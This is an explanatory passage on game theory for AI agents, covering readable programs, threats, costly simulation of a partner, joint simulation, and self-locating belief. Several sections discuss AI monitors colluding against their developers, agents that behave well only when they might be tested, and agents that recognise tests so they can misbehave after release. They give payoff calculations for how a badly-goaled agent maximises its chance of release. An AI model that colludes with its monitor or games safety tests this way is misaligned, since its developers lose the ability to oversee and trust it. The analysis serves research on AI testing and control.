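When programs required 80% confidence, every simulated population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated fully at 0.48. These figures depend on the eight programs, how the researchers blurred the information, and an unproven assumption about proof lengths. With another blurring method, the threshold for cooperation at 50% confidence was 0.07. Still, the results suggest that partial information can be enough for cooperation if it concerns how the other agent will behave.

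#### Is this the code that will run?

All these results assume that each designer runs the program it submitted. A fund could publish FairBot and secretly run a program that cleans its streets. If the other fund believed what it read, the cheat would get 50,000 and the other 20,000. If every fund could do this, no fund should believe what it read, and both would get 30,000 again.

In the experiments, the researchers ran the programs themselves. Real agents would need a neutral party to run them, or a smart contract, which is a program on a shared network that neither side can change alone. The secure hardware described earlier could also help. Any guarantee that an agent runs its published program would have to cover everything that affects the decision, including private data and any way for the owner to intervene at the last moment. For example, if a fund's program checks a secret file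 before donating, publishing the program reveals very little about whether the fund will donate.

### Threats and collusion

An agent whose program others can read can make threats as well as promises. Suppose Fund 1 publishes this rule: "If you give all your money to the climate, I will give $5,500 to it and spend $4,500 on my streets. Otherwise I will spend everything on my streets." Fund 2 gets 31,000 by accepting and 30,000 by refusing, so it should accept. If it does, Fund 1 gets 44,500. If Fund 2 publishes the same demand at the same time, neither fund meets the other's demand and both get 30,000.

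Here Fund 1 threatens to do what it would have done anyway. Visible code can also make a threat credible when carrying it out would hurt the player who made it. In the first disarmament game, each player could cooperate, defect or choose Painful, and without any agreement both defected and got 1. Suppose your opponent publishes a program that plays Painful unless your program cooperates. If yours does cooperate, the opponent's program defects 80% of the time and cooperates the other 20%. You get 3 when it cooperates and nothing when it defects, so cooperating gives you 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average. Against Painful you can get at most 0.5, so you should give in, although you would have got 1 if nobody could publish a program.

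Carrying out that threat would earn your opponent 0.5, while defecting would earn it 1. A person might back down, but a program will run as written. Your best defence is to have already published a program that defects regardless of threats, so your opponent gains nothing by making one. Each side therefore has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it understands the situation well.

Cooperation between AI systems can also be dangerous. Some safety methods have one AI system check another's work and report problems. If each system would gain by reporting the other but both would do better if neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which their developers want them to defect by reporting. Levine warns that AI systems that can read each other might collude against the people they work for in ways those people couldn't detect. Duclaux and colleagues therefore propose that developers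 control what such systems can learn about each other. For example, a developer might give a monitoring system full access to the agent it watches but hide the monitor's code and instructions from that agent.

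## Simulating the other agent before dealing with it

The programs in the last section could run one another without spending time or money. In practice, running a copy of someone else's agent takes both, so an agent that could check its partner this way may decide not to. Its partner may then take advantage of that.

### The trust game

Researchers often study this problem with the trust game. Player 1 has $10 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the experimenter triples it to $30, and player 2 can return any part of that. In Conitzer and Oesterheld's example, player 2 returns $15, which leaves each player with $15. If player 1 had kept the money, player 1 would have had $10 and player 2 nothing. But player 2 moves last and gains nothing by returning money, so if player 1 foresees this, player 1 keeps the $10.

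People do better than this. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe ran the best-known experiment in 1995, with 32 pairs of players. According to the economics education site EconPort, 30 of the 32 first players sent something, and the average amount sent was $5.16. Of the 28 second players whose partners sent more than $1, 12 returned more than their partner had sent and 12 returned $1 or nothing. On average, the first players got back slightly less than they sent.

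### Paying to check

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds one option to games of this kind. Before choosing, player 1 can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to learn exactly what player 2's agent will do, and then make the best reply. Player 2's agent either doesn't find out that it was simulated or can't react to it.

In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble shares some of the assistant's code, so that for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to simulate it. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are Alice's first and then Bobble's:

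| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice simulates first** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate. But then Alice would be wasting $7,000 each time and would do better to trust Bobble without simulating. If she did that, Bobble would defect. So in any equilibrium where Alice simulates, both players have to be somewhat unpredictable.

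Compared with simulating, blind trust saves Alice 7 but loses her 100 whenever Bobble defects, so the two options are equally good for her only if Bobble defects 7% of the time. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets 150 if Alice trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, which averages 25 if she trusts blindly one time in six (150/6 = 25). So Alice simulates five times out of six, and Bobble defects against her while she trusts blindly in about 1.2% of dealings (7% of one-sixth). On average, Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25, whereas without simulation both would get nothing.

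The same calculation works for other costs:

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | 6.25 | 25 |
| More than 20 | usually | never | 0 | 0 |

How often Alice simulates Bobble depends only on how tempted Bobble is to defect, not on the cost of simulating. If Bobble could get only 50 by defecting, checking half the time would be enough. A lower cost makes Bobble more honest, but only Alice benefits. Bobble wants the cost to be below 20 but has no reason to reduce it further, so companies may not make their agents as easy to check as their customers would like.

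Some blind trust is therefore part of the equilibrium. Trust can also help when agents meet repeatedly. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as a habit of checking a partner less often. It finds that in many repeated games, evolution favours agents with this habit, which increases cooperation.

As with the other remedies, the bad outcome is still an equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, even simulating isn't worth the $7,000 it costs, so she walks out, and Bobble then has no reason to become more honest.

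### Where simulation helps and where it hurts

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the trust example is typical of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle. They define these as games where both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if player 2 could first announce and commit to an action. Suppose simulating player 2 lowers player 1's payoff by a small enough amount, and whenever player 1 has several best replies, player 2 is indifferent among them. Such a game then has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it.

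When simulation takes few resources, it also makes most games easier to solve. If the payoffs contain no coincidences, such as exact ties, each player in an equilibrium uses either one action or a mixture of two. A computer can find every equilibrium of such a game in time proportional to the size of the payoff table, whereas without simulation even finding one can be slow. But games with ties can stay as hard as before. It is also computationally hard, in general, to tell whether simulation will introduce an equilibrium at least as good for both players as all the old ones.

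Simulation can also harm the player who uses it, even when it is free. In the following game, player 1 picks the row and can simulate player 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Left is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does, so player 1 chooses Down and gets 2, while player 2 gets 1. Free simulation lets player 2 commit to Right, because player 1 can see that choice before responding. This creates a second equilibrium in which player 1's best response is Up, and player 1 gets 1 while player 2 gets 2.

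In another example, simulation leaves both players worse off. Player 1 invites player 2 to join a start-up that will earn each of them 100. Player 2 will keep the money in an account with a four-letter password, which player 1 can try to guess. A correct guess raises player 1's payoff to 200 and leaves player 2 with −10. A wrong guess sends player 1 to jail, for a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation player 1 won't guess, and the partnership goes ahead. If player 1 can easily simulate player 2's choice of password, player 1 can steal the money. Player 2 foresees this and turns down the offer, so neither earns anything.

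Alice needs to know whether Bobble's assistant will rob her, and both gain if she can find out through simulation. In the start-up game, however, cooperation depends on player 2 being able to keep a secret, which simulation can reveal.

### When the simulated agent can toss a coin

If an agent bases its choice on a random number that nobody can predict, a simulation can show only how likely each action is, not which one the agent will take. For example, knowing that a robot plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability doesn't help you beat it.

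Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, show that unpredictable randomisation can destroy the benefit of simulation. For example, suppose Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will act for him. If the robot cooperates, each gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob gains $100,000 and Alice loses $100,000. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. If she could predict its exact action, the earlier reasoning would apply, and Bob would defect 2% of the time. Alice could then expect $17,600 and Bob $20,000.

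Now suppose Alice can learn only the robot's probabilities. Bob can replace a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice will still trust it after simulating it. He can lower that rate to 100/120, or about 83.3%, where she expects to gain nothing by trusting the robot. At 85% she would recover the 2 she spent on the simulation, but that money is already spent when she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob has no reason to stop there. Alice can foresee this, so she doesn't pay for a simulation. Without one, Bob's best robot always defects, so she walks out.

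#### Comparison with a leader who commits first

Economists have long studied a similar situation called a Stackelberg game, in which a leader publicly commits to a possibly random strategy and a follower then responds. As the leader, Bob would announce a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, or very slightly more, and could expect about 33.3. Alice would accept even though she would gain almost nothing, because seeing the announcement is free. When she has to pay to simulate the robot, she needs a profit that covers the cost, but Bob can't commit to leaving her that profit, and he never knows whether she has run the simulation.

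Being able to randomise therefore helps Bob if his commitment is public but hurts him if Alice must pay to see it. With only robots that always do the same thing, he would get 20 instead of 33.3 from a public commitment, but costly simulation would work.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't give both players a better equilibrium in any game where the simulated agent sees the other player's move before it acts. The proof assumes that the agent never picks a reply when another would be better for both players. Many commercial dealings have this order of moves, since the customer often pays first.

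#### Trusting a little

Simulation can work again if Alice has a safer way to trust the robot. Suppose she can secretly keep her money in a more secure bank, which reduces the profit from cooperation to 10 each but limits what the robot can take by defecting to 25. Bob still wants to lower the robot's rate of cooperation, but below 75/85, or about 88.2%, Alice would switch to the secure bank after simulating. That would reduce his expected payoff from 29.4 to 11.8, so he stops at 88.2%. At that rate, fully trusting the robot earns Alice about 5.9 on average, more than the simulation costs.

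In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually submits the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he submits one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise uses the secure bank without checking. Alice expects to gain about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2. Alice would gain 17.6 with exact prediction, but both still do better than if she walked out.

Unpredictable randomness also has an advantage in the start-up game, where player 2 can generate the password at random so that a simulation reveals nothing useful about it. Kovařík and colleagues combine this game with the secure-bank example to prove that, in some games, simulation helps both players only if it can't predict random choices.

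### Watching a simulation together

In these models, only one player can simulate the other. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead studies a device that both agents use together. It runs copies of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma they face and shows both agents the result before they choose.

A single simulation isn't enough to secure cooperation. If the simulated agents have no simulation device of their own, any agent that sees a result on its screen knows that it is a real agent. It defects because nobody will respond to its choice.

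The solution is to give the simulated agents the same device, so that they first watch another simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. Each time, there is a small probability, say 1%, that the device won't run a further simulation, so the chain ends after 99 simulations on average. The innermost pair acts without seeing anything. The next pair sees that result and acts, the pair after that sees both results, and so on up to the real pair. Only the real pair's choices count, but an agent that sees a list of earlier results can't tell whether it belongs to the real pair.

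This is a repeated game in disguise. The innermost simulation is the first round, and the real interaction is the last. Each pair knows what happened in all the earlier rounds but not whether another will follow. In an ordinary repeated game every round counts, whereas here only the last one does, but the two turn out to be equivalent. Let p be the probability that the device agrees to run a further simulation. The chance that the real interaction comes after exactly k simulations is

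pᵏ(1 − p).

In a repeated game with a discount factor of p, a payoff that comes after k earlier rounds has this same share of the total weight. Any pair of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games, so the games have the same equilibria.

Agents that will meet only once can therefore get the benefits of meeting repeatedly. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, grim trigger is an equilibrium if p is at least 1/3, so a device that runs the simulation only 40% of the time would be enough. Unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, which simulates its opponent separately, agents with this device can use the whole shared history and reach every outcome that the folk theorem allows.

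Joint simulation also has the same problems as repeated games. One agent could insist on defecting whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten, and punish the other for objecting. Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to make everyone better off in practice, because the players would have to agree to use it. That should rule out results worse than they would get without it, but the results could still be very unequal.

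Cooperation would break down if the agents knew the maximum number of simulations, just as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. If the device never ran more than three, a pair that saw three results would know that it was real and defect, and cooperation would unravel from there. Every computer can run only so many simulations, so the agents must be unsure where the limit is. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a worker who has to pull a lever for each simulation and at some point runs out of patience.

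### How well do language models fit these assumptions?

#### Randomness

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible token a probability, and the software usually picks one with a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the generator's output looks random but follows from a starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the same seed, model, input and computing conditions would get the same text. Without the seed, a simulator can learn only how often the agent takes each action. One different token early on may lead to a quite different action.

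Whoever runs the agent can therefore partly choose which of the two papers on costly simulation describes their situation. Bob could reveal his robot's random seed, which would let Alice predict its exact action and make cooperation possible. If the robot also has to choose a password, he could use a separate, secret source of randomness for that.

A fixed seed and a temperature of zero don't always guarantee the same output, according to recent research cited in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). One reason is that servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding and sometimes the next token. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab solved this problem in 2025 for one small model, which then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs but was about 61.5% slower.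 LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version, which also lets users set a seed for each request. Exact prediction is therefore possible, but only if the agent's operator accepts slower service.

If the operator doesn't, the simulator has to run the agent many times and count how often it cooperates. With 100 runs, the standard error for an agent that cooperates 88% of the time is about 3 percentage points. Alice would need several hundred runs to distinguish the 88.2% robot from the 83.3% one. This might cost a few dollars for a short exchange of text, but an agent that works for hours would be much more expensive to check.

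#### Private prompts and memory

A language-model agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, memory, retrieved documents and tools. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if any of these change, the model isn't facing the same situation again. The other side may have good reasons to keep them secret, for example if they include a customer's highest acceptable price. As with published code, it could also cheat by running something other than what it disclosed.

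A trusted third party could help with both problems. Kovarik and colleagues describe two donors, Alice and Bob, who each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. Each sends a program to Cecile, whom they have authorised to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. She runs the joint simulation and donates whatever amounts the real pair of programs outputs. The donors don't have to see each other's programs, and they can't swap their own afterwards. Two companies could similarly give their agents' prompts and memories to a neutral operator, though the operator would then hold both companies' secrets.

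Simulations don't have to be perfect to deter defection. If Alice always simulated Bobble's assistant but misjudged it with probability e, Bobble would get 150e on average by defecting and 25(1 − e) by cooperating, so Bobble would do better by defecting only if e were above one in seven. A simulation with slightly wrong instructions might well be accurate enough, unless Bobble had chosen which instructions to leave out.

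#### Copying the setting

Cecile's job is easy because the programs see only a list of numbers. If the agents had to make their donations through their owners' online bank accounts, she would need a convincing copy of each bank's website, with the right balances and past payments. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty of simulating an agent rises sharply as it interacts more with the outside world. Recordings of real websites are easier to make than working copies, but they are no use once the agent does something nobody recorded.

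Even a small difference between a simulation and the real situation, such as the date, can hide how an agent will behave. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* mentions HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges when people tested them, but began to reject those cartridges after a software update. The printers needed no sophisticated reasoning to do this, because HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update. A simulation set to the date of testing would have missed it.

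One way around this is to use a simpler agent for the decision that others need to predict. Kovarik and colleagues suggest asking whether some agent is advanced enough for the task but simple enough to simulate convincingly. A company could let a capable model research a deal and draft its terms, then leave the choice between cooperating and defecting to a short program that sees only those terms. The other side would have to simulate only the short program, as long as the capable model couldn't override it.

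## When an agent cannot tell whether it is the simulated copy

A good simulation looks the same from the inside as the real situation. So whenever an agent that knows others may simulate it makes a choice, it has to consider that it may be the simulated copy. What it should do depends partly on how likely that is, and philosophers disagree about how to calculate that probability.

### One emergency or two

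Conitzer and Oesterheld introduce the problem through an example in which an AI takes control of a car only in a serious emergency, such as when the driver falls asleep. The car keeps no record of these events. Half of all drivers are good and have one such emergency while they own the car, and the other half are bad and have two. The AI has just been activated and must estimate how likely it is that its driver is good.

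This is a case of imperfect recall, because the AI no longer knows whether it has woken before. Its uncertainty is partly self-locating. Even if it knew its driver was bad, it couldn't tell whether this was the first emergency or the second.

One answer is that the driver is good with probability 1/3. Among 100 cars, the 50 good drivers cause 50 awakenings and the 50 bad drivers cause 100. One awakening in three therefore happens with a good driver, and the AI cannot tell which of the 150 awakenings it is in. Philosophers call people who give this answer thirders.

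Halfers say the probability that the driver is good is 1/2. The AI knew from the start that half of all drivers are good and that it would wake at least once with either kind, so halfers think waking up gives it no reason to change its estimate.

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) set out the original version of this puzzle for philosophers. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has made her forget Monday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

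Elga argues for 1/3 without counting awakenings over many trials:

1. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would seem exactly alike to her, so she should think them equally likely. "Tails and Monday" is therefore as likely as "tails and Tuesday".
2. The researchers don't need the result until Monday night, so they could toss the coin then. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, she would be waiting for a fair coin to land, and should give heads a probability of 1/2. "Heads and Monday" is therefore as likely as "tails and Monday".
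3. These three possibilities are equally likely and there are no others, so each has a probability of 1/3.

The dispute continues. Zhang (2026), in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, describes 1/3 as the dominant answer but defends 1/2. Zhang objects to step 2, because a Beauty who knows that the coin is still in the researchers' pocket has information that she lacks if they tossed it on Sunday. In Zhang's view, "heads and Monday" has a probability of 1/2 and the two tails possibilities have 1/4 each. Zhang compares thirders to the mathematician d'Alembert, who thought that two coin tosses had a 2/3 chance of producing at least one head because he treated three possible results (heads at once, tails then heads, and tails twice) as equally likely.

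Zhang's answer has an awkward consequence if the AI learns that this is its driver's first emergency. It should then assign a probability of 2/3 to the driver being good, since 1/2 divided by 3/4 is 2/3. Yet all 100 cars have a first emergency, and only 50 of them have good drivers. Some halfers avoid this by answering 1/2 both before and after the AI learns that it is the first emergency, but they have to give up the usual rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

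The two camps may be answering different questions. Zhang describes an example by Berry Groisman in which someone puts one green ball in a box whenever a coin lands heads and two red balls whenever it lands tails. Half the tosses add a green ball, but only a third of the balls are green. Groisman thinks Beauty's question is like asking about a ball drawn from the box, while Zhang thinks it is like asking about a toss.

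### Why betting doesn't settle it

Using the wrong probability might lead to bad decisions, which would show who is right. Suppose that after each emergency, the AI can hand control back or drive the owner home itself. Handing back is worth 3 with a good driver, who values the freedom, but does harm worth 2 each time with a bad driver. If the AI always hands back, the half of cars with good drivers gain 3 from one emergency and the half with bad drivers lose 4 over two, an average loss of 0.5. The AI should therefore keep control. If the harm were only 1 each time, handing back would gain 0.5 on average.

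The AI's choice in the car depends on its decision theory as well as its probabilities. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it considers only what its present choice causes. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it also considers the other emergency, because it will have exactly the same information then and so will presumably make the same choice.

| How the AI reasons | Value of handing back if the harm is 2 | Value of handing back if the harm is 1 |
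|---|---|---|
| **Plan made in advance** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Thirder with CDT** | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| **Halfer with EDT** | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Halfer with CDT** | 0.5 (wrong) | 1 |
| **Thirder with EDT** | −1.67 | −0.33 (wrong) |

When an agent decides whether to hand back control, it should count a bad driver's second emergency once. A thirder includes that emergency in the probability, and an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) includes it in the payoff. A halfer who follows causal decision theory (CDT) therefore leaves it out and is too willing to hand back control. A thirder who follows EDT counts it twice and is too cautious.

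Philosophers often test such combinations with a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock published one in 2004 that works on halfers who follow CDT. Before the experiment, Beauty accepts a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. Each time she wakes, she accepts another that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Every bet looks fair to her, but she loses 5 either way, because if the coin lands tails she wakes twice and loses 10 each time.

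*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes Rachael Briggs's 2010 proof that no set of bets can guarantee a loss for thirders who follow CDT or halfers who follow EDT. So you can't use Beauty's bets to choose between 1/3 and 1/2 until you have chosen a decision theory.

#### A trap for evidential decision theory

Conitzer noticed that Briggs's proof assumes Beauty has the same information each time she wakes. In his variant, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and she can see the colour of her room. One coin toss determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. This gives four equally likely sequences.

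Before the experiment, Beauty can accept a bet that wins 22 if one of the rooms is grey and otherwise loses 20. In each white or black room, she can accept another that loses 24 if one of the rooms is grey and otherwise wins 9. If she accepts every bet, she always loses 2:

| Monday | Tuesday | Bet before the experiment | Bets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |
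| White | Black | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | 9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | 22 | −24 | −2 |

The first bet gains 1 on average, so it is worth accepting. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room. Halfers and thirders agree that the three sequences that include a white room are equally likely. Under CDT, she expects 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 from the second bet and refuses it. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is strong evidence that she also accepts in a black one. She therefore expects 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she accepts and is caught in the trap.

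She mistakenly ignores the sequence in the bottom row because a white room rules it out. In that sequence, her habit of accepting in black rooms costs her 24. Always accepting the second bet loses 3 on average when judged in advance.

A defender of EDT could deny that Beauty's choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, because if you saw Kim being kind to someone on her left, you would expect her to be kind to people on her right too.

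The trap also works without memory loss, on two Beauties who share a bank account, one of whom wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones. Two copies of an AI agent that work for the same principal with slightly different instructions are in a similar position. Conitzer considers this a serious objection to EDT, the theory that most directly supports cooperating with a copy. An agent could avoid the trap by choosing a plan before it learns the colour of its room and sticking to it.

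### A trust game with one simulation

The same reasoning applies to an agent that may be in a simulation. In the trust game, player 1 can send player 2 $10, which triples to $30. Suppose player 2 is an AI agent that can either return an agreed amount, r, or keep everything. Player 1 simulates the agent exactly once, at no cost, and sends the money only if the simulated copy returns r.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the dilemma of an agent that cares only about real money and can't tell whether it is the simulated copy. If it is in the simulation, it should return the money so that player 1 will send real money, but if it is in the real game, it would rather keep everything.

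Suppose the agent returns r with probability x and makes a fresh random choice each time. The simulated copy returns r with probability x, so player 1 sends the money with probability x. Once the money arrives, the real agent keeps 30 − rx on average. Its expected payoff is therefore

x(30 − rx) = 30x − rx².

This rises with x until x = 15/r. If r is 15 or less, it rises all the way to x = 1, so always returning the money is best. If r is 20, the best x is 15/20 = 0.75, which gives the agent 0.75 × (30 − 15) = $11.25, compared with $10 if it always returns the money.

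| Amount player 1 asks for | Best x for the agent | Agent's average payoff | Player 1's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $20 | $10 |
| $15 | 1 | $15 | $15 |
| $20 | 0.75 | $11.25 | $13.75 |
| $30 | 0.5 | $7.50 | $12.50 |

Player 1 does best by asking for $15, an equal split. If player 1 asks for more, the agent cheats just often enough to keep player 1's average return from sending the money at $15, and player 1 sends the money less often.

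#### The same answer from the inside

An agent in the middle of this game can reach the same answer without planning ahead. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) defines a general form of thirding, in which an agent weights each point in the game where it might be by how often it gets there. The agent always reaches the simulation but reaches the real game only with probability x, so it assigns probability 1/(1 + x) to being in the simulation.

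Suppose the agent's plan is always to return the money, so x is 1 and it gives each location a probability of 1/2. Under CDT, it considers breaking the plan just this once. Returning the money yields 30 − r in either location. Keeping it yields 30 if this is the real game and nothing if this is the simulation, for an average of 15. So the agent sticks to the plan as long as r is no more than 15, as before.

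If r is 20 and the agent's plan is an x of 0.75, the chance that it is in the simulation is 1/1.75, or 4/7. Returning the money in the simulation leads to an average payoff of 15, because the real agent will follow the plan. Returning it in the real game leaves the agent with 10. On average, returning the money is therefore worth 4/7 × 15 + 3/7 × 10, or about 12.86. Keeping it is worth the same amount, 3/7 × 30, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

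A halfer who follows EDT reaches the same answer more directly. It treats any change in its own x as a change in both places, so it maximises x(30 − rx).

Tewolde and colleagues build on 2022 work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, which found that this agreement is general, meaning that the best plan made in advance is always stable, both for thirders who follow CDT and for halfers who follow EDT. But a stable plan needn't be the best one. Suppose player 1 runs two simulations and sends the money only if the agent returns r in both. The agent's payoff is now x²(30 − rx), and always returning the money is best for any r up to $20, so the extra simulation lets player 1 ask for more. With nine simulations, the limit is $27. However, never returning the money is also stable under CDT. An agent with that plan expects its other simulated copy to keep the money, so it gains nothing by returning it just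 this once. The plan isn't stable under EDT, because an agent that follows EDT considers switching in both simulations at once.

### Simulated markets and safety tests

In Conitzer and Oesterheld's stock exchange example, regulators run copies of trading agents in a simulated market and fine the owners of agents whose copies use a harmful strategy. An agent that can't tell whether it is in the real market or the simulated one has to take the fine into account whenever it considers using that strategy.

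Suppose regulators run one simulated session for every 99 real ones. Halfers and thirders should agree that the agent has a 1% chance of being in the simulation, because the number of sessions isn't in doubt. Elga (2004) defends the principle behind this in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, arguing that if Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, he should think he is equally likely to be the duplicate or the original.

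If the harmful strategy gains g in a real session and the fine is F, using it is worth 0.99g − 0.01F on average. The fine therefore has to be more than 99 times the gain to deter the agent. If regulators ran as many simulated sessions as real ones, any fine greater than the gain would be enough. If they noticed the strategy in only half of the simulated sessions where an agent used it, they would have to double the fine. Human traders also face occasional inspections, but they can often tell when an inspector is present.

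Safety testing can work in a similar way. In their 2026 benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues model a tester that releases an agent only if it behaves well in every simulation. Such testing screens out agents that misbehave and gives an agent with bad goals a reason to behave well in case it is being tested.

In one of their examples, an agent that reaches the real world gets a payoff of 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs at most two simulations. If each goes ahead with probability 4/5, the agent's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which gives it about a 48% chance of release, so two simulations are far too few to make it safe. An agent that prefers to behave well is always released. If the tester always ran nine simulations, the first agent's best plan would be to behave well every time.

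A real agent will face many kinds of situation, so a tester might check a self-driving car in the city, on the motorway and in bad weather. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent may behave perfectly in one kind of situation so that it will be released and can misbehave in another. You would therefore learn little about the car's goals from perfect behaviour in the city tests.

### What weakens the effect

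All of this depends on the agent being unable to tell a simulation from reality. Tewolde and colleagues mention the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests. Such software can pass every test and then behave differently on the road.

Even partial recognition can remove Player 1's gain from trusting the agent. Suppose the agent in the trust game has a 50% chance of recognising where it is, in both the simulation and the real game. It returns the money if it recognises the simulation and keeps everything if it recognises the real game. Otherwise it is as unsure as before. Player 1 can now ask for up to $20 before the unsure agent starts to cheat, but the real agent returns the money only half of the time. Player 1 therefore gets back $10 on average, no more than it started with, and asking for a different amount doesn't help. Recent studies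 find that language models can often tell tests from real use.

Memory can have the same effect. If the agent remembers being simulated and knows that player 1 runs only one simulation, it can be sure that the money is real.

The effect also depends on what the simulated copy wants. Kovarik and colleagues assume that simulated agents care about what happens in the simulation only because of its effect on the real world. Suppose the agent in the trust game instead wanted as much money as possible in whichever world it was in. It would then gain r by keeping the money in either world, so it would always keep it, even if it were completely unsure which world it was in. Player 1 would therefore never send any.

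Kovarik and colleagues assume that an agent's goals concern only what happens outside the simulation. This may well be true of an agent that works for a real customer, because simulated money is no use to the customer. It may not be true of an agent that has learned only to get a high score on its current task, since the score would matter to it just as much in a simulation.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

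In the trust game, an agent can find its best plan with a little school algebra, but larger problems can be much harder. When an agent has imperfect recall, its average payoff is always a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, such as 30x − rx². Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues show that any polynomial can also describe the payoff in some problem of this kind. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial in general. It is NP-hard even if the agent faces only one kind of situation and the game lasts three steps. With perfect recall, the equivalent problem for a single agent is easy.

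For a 2026 benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues generated 61 problems and gave them to Gurobi, a commercial program that can prove it has found the best plan. Gurobi finished only 28% of them, usually with a four-hour limit. On simulation problems, it failed once the tree of possible events had more than about 100,000 points. Methods that improve a plan step by step did much better, and one of them handled a simulation problem with about four million points in seven minutes. These methods find plans that are stable under causal decision theory (CDT), which may not be the best plans. They matched Gurobi's plans in the listed examples that Gurobi finished, but the researchers could also construct problems where they did arbitrarily badly.

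When a player can forget her earlier choices, a game with more than one player may have no equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a footballer taking a penalty. She chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, when she has forgotten her first choice. Her shot works only if the two choices match, and the goalkeeper tries to guess the side. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper will dive that way, so she has to choose each side half of the time. But then her two choices differ half of the time, and she would do better by always picking left, which the goalkeeper would soon exploit. No pair of strategies is stable, and working out whether a given game has an equilibrium is computationally hard.

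The footballer could solve her problem if one coin toss decided both of her choices, but that would be a form of memory. Copies of an AI agent could do something similar by sharing a random seed that their opponent can't see.

A tester and an agent that keep adjusting to each other could also lack an equilibrium, so nobody could predict how they would end up behaving. The tester can avoid this by announcing how often it will run simulations and sticking to that. Then only the agent has a choice to make, and a single agent always has a best plan, even if it is hard to find.

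## What groups of current AI agents do

Game theory explains how well-meaning agents could fail together, but experiments are needed to find out whether real agents do. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which groups of Claude agents shared a computer system, a market or a piece of software. Many of the groups did badly, though not always for the reasons described in game theory.

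One way to find the cause of a group's harm is to imagine a single agent with the same goals in charge of everything. If that agent would have done the same harm, the goals themselves were bad. In the quality-choice game, a single agent would have given humanity almost the best possible service, so the damage came from how the two agents interacted.

### Acting alike

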